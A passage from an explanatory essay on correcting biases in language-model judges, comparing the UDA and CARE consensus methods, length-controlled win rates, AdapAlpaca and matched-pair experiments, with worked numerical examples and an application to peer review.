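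Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, had ten models answer 500 prompts and judge one another's answers. Each judge's verdicts produce a set of Elo ratings, which change after every comparison:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is normally 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets how much one comparison counts. UDA, short for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, uses a small neural network to set a different K for each comparison and to replace the 1 or 0 with a value in between. The network's inputs are numerical representations of the two answers and the judge's own answer to the same prompt. It can therefore give less weight to a win by an answer that closely resembles the judge's own. Training moves each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges and uses no human labels.

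On 100 new prompts, UDA reduced the spread between judges' ratings by 63% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. But averaging the ten judges' ordinary ratings worked better, with a correlation of 0.89. UDA may still be useful to someone who can run only one judge after training.

Another test shows that agreement is a risky target, because a correction can raise it while making the scores less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed slightly more than under the full method, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below its level before correction.

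Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, their consensus will be a "bias average". For example, Soumik's five judges had style bias scores from 0.10 to 0.76, with an average of 0.53. A correction that moved each judge's score halfway to that average would halve the disagreement but leave the average bias unchanged. It would also raise the score of GPT-4o, the least biased judge, from 0.10 to 0.32.

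Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, address shared bias directly. Their method treats each judge's scores as a mixture of the text's true quality, hidden factors that influence several judges, such as a liking for long answers, and noise. For numerical scores, it works roughly as follows:

1. Measure how each pair of judges' scores vary together once the other judges' scores are taken into account.
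2. Separate links between particular judges from patterns that run through many of them.
3. Break the widespread patterns into factors and treat the strongest one as quality.
4. Combine the judges' scores, giving more weight to those most closely tied to that factor.

Across 12 public benchmarks, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges.

The third step is the weak point because it assumes that quality is the strongest shared factor in the judges' scores. That is probably true when the answers range from excellent to terrible, but it may not be when comparing the best current models, whose answers differ little in quality and a lot in formatting. If quality moves the scores by a standard deviation of 0.5 and markdown moves them by 0.8, the strongest factor is markdown, and the method would mislabel the judges' formatting bias as quality. Zhao and colleagues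 suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when this is a danger.

Like any method of this kind, CARE can separate quality from style only if judges differ in how much each one affects them. If every judge adds half a point for markdown, nothing in their scores distinguishes it from half a point of quality, so finding the bias requires evidence from outside the panel. Agreement between judges is therefore a reasonable target when their biases favour different answers, as with self-preference, but a poor one for formatting, which all five of Soumik's judges favoured.

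### When better answers are also longer

A regression attributes to length the effect of anything that correlates with it. Suppose a judge has no length bias and rewards only useful content, and a model's answers contain more useful content exactly when they are longer. Suppose also that this content gives the model an average log odds advantage of 0.8, so it should win about 69% of the time. Because longer answers win more often, the regression assigns the whole 0.8 to the length term. Setting the length gap to zero then gives a win rate of 50%, which removes the model's entire advantage from useful content.

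This is an extreme case, but milder versions are probably common, since longer answers often carry more information. LMSYS raises the same problem and gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be correct.

Scale AI's control for loading time may have removed a preference for better answers along with the bias toward slower ones. People in its study preferred slower answers, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Controlling for loading time alone dropped the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it answers, from second place to seventh. But thinking versions of Claude did beat the ordinary ones on difficult prompts, so people presumably preferred some of the slower answers because they were better.

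The correction can also remove too little length bias. In AlpacaEval, each model has its own length coefficient, so estimating it requires some answers that are longer than the baseline's and some that are shorter. If a model's answers are always longer by about the same amount, the length term is nearly constant and the regression can't separate it from the model term. A model term of 0 with a length effect of 0.7 fits the verdicts as well as a model term of 0.7 with no length effect, but the first gives a corrected win rate of 50% and the second gives 67%. Dubois and colleagues' penalty on large length coefficients moves the estimate towards 67%, which leaves any real length bias in place. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this problem, and suggests prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers.

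Hu and colleagues avoid the regression with AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer in the same length range. This method makes no assumption about how the judge's preference grows with length. However, a model whose answers are longer because they contain useful extra material still gets no credit for that material, since its answers are compared with others of similar length.

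### When matched pairs are needed

Matched pairs like Soumik's avoid the main weakness of regression, the correlation between style and quality, because the experimenter decides which version gets the headings or the padding. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown for this reason.

A developer can use matched pairs to estimate the bias and then correct ordinary verdicts for it. In the worked example, the length coefficient was 0.9. Suppose an experiment with padded answers shows that the same judge's preference for filler accounts for only 0.4 of this. The other 0.5 would then reflect useful content, or at least something other than filler. Subtracting 0.4 instead of 0.9 gives an average win rate of 52%, compared with 59% uncorrected and 43% with the full correction. The tested model now appears roughly as good as the baseline, rather than better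 or worse.

This depends on the experiment's padding resembling the padding in real answers. A judge might spot a repeated paragraph but give a higher score for three plausible sentences that add nothing.

Matched pairs matter even more for correcting a single verdict. A regression estimates how much length helps on average over many comparisons. It might lower a judge's preference for one long answer from 60% to 43%, even though the judge may have preferred that answer because the short one contained an error. A leaderboard can tolerate some of these mistakes because it averages hundreds of verdicts to rank models, not individual answers. Peer review decides on individual papers, so a correction that is right on average can still cause a paper to be wrongly rejected.

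The same goes for adding a fixed bonus to every paper with cautious wording. The bonus would correct for unfair penalties, but it would also raise the scores of papers whose caution fairly reflected weak evidence. For a paper near the cutoff, a better check is to have the judge score both the original and a reworded version that makes the same claims. If the scores differ by more than the judge's normal variation between runs, style may have decided the outcome, and an editor can ask a person to look at the paper.
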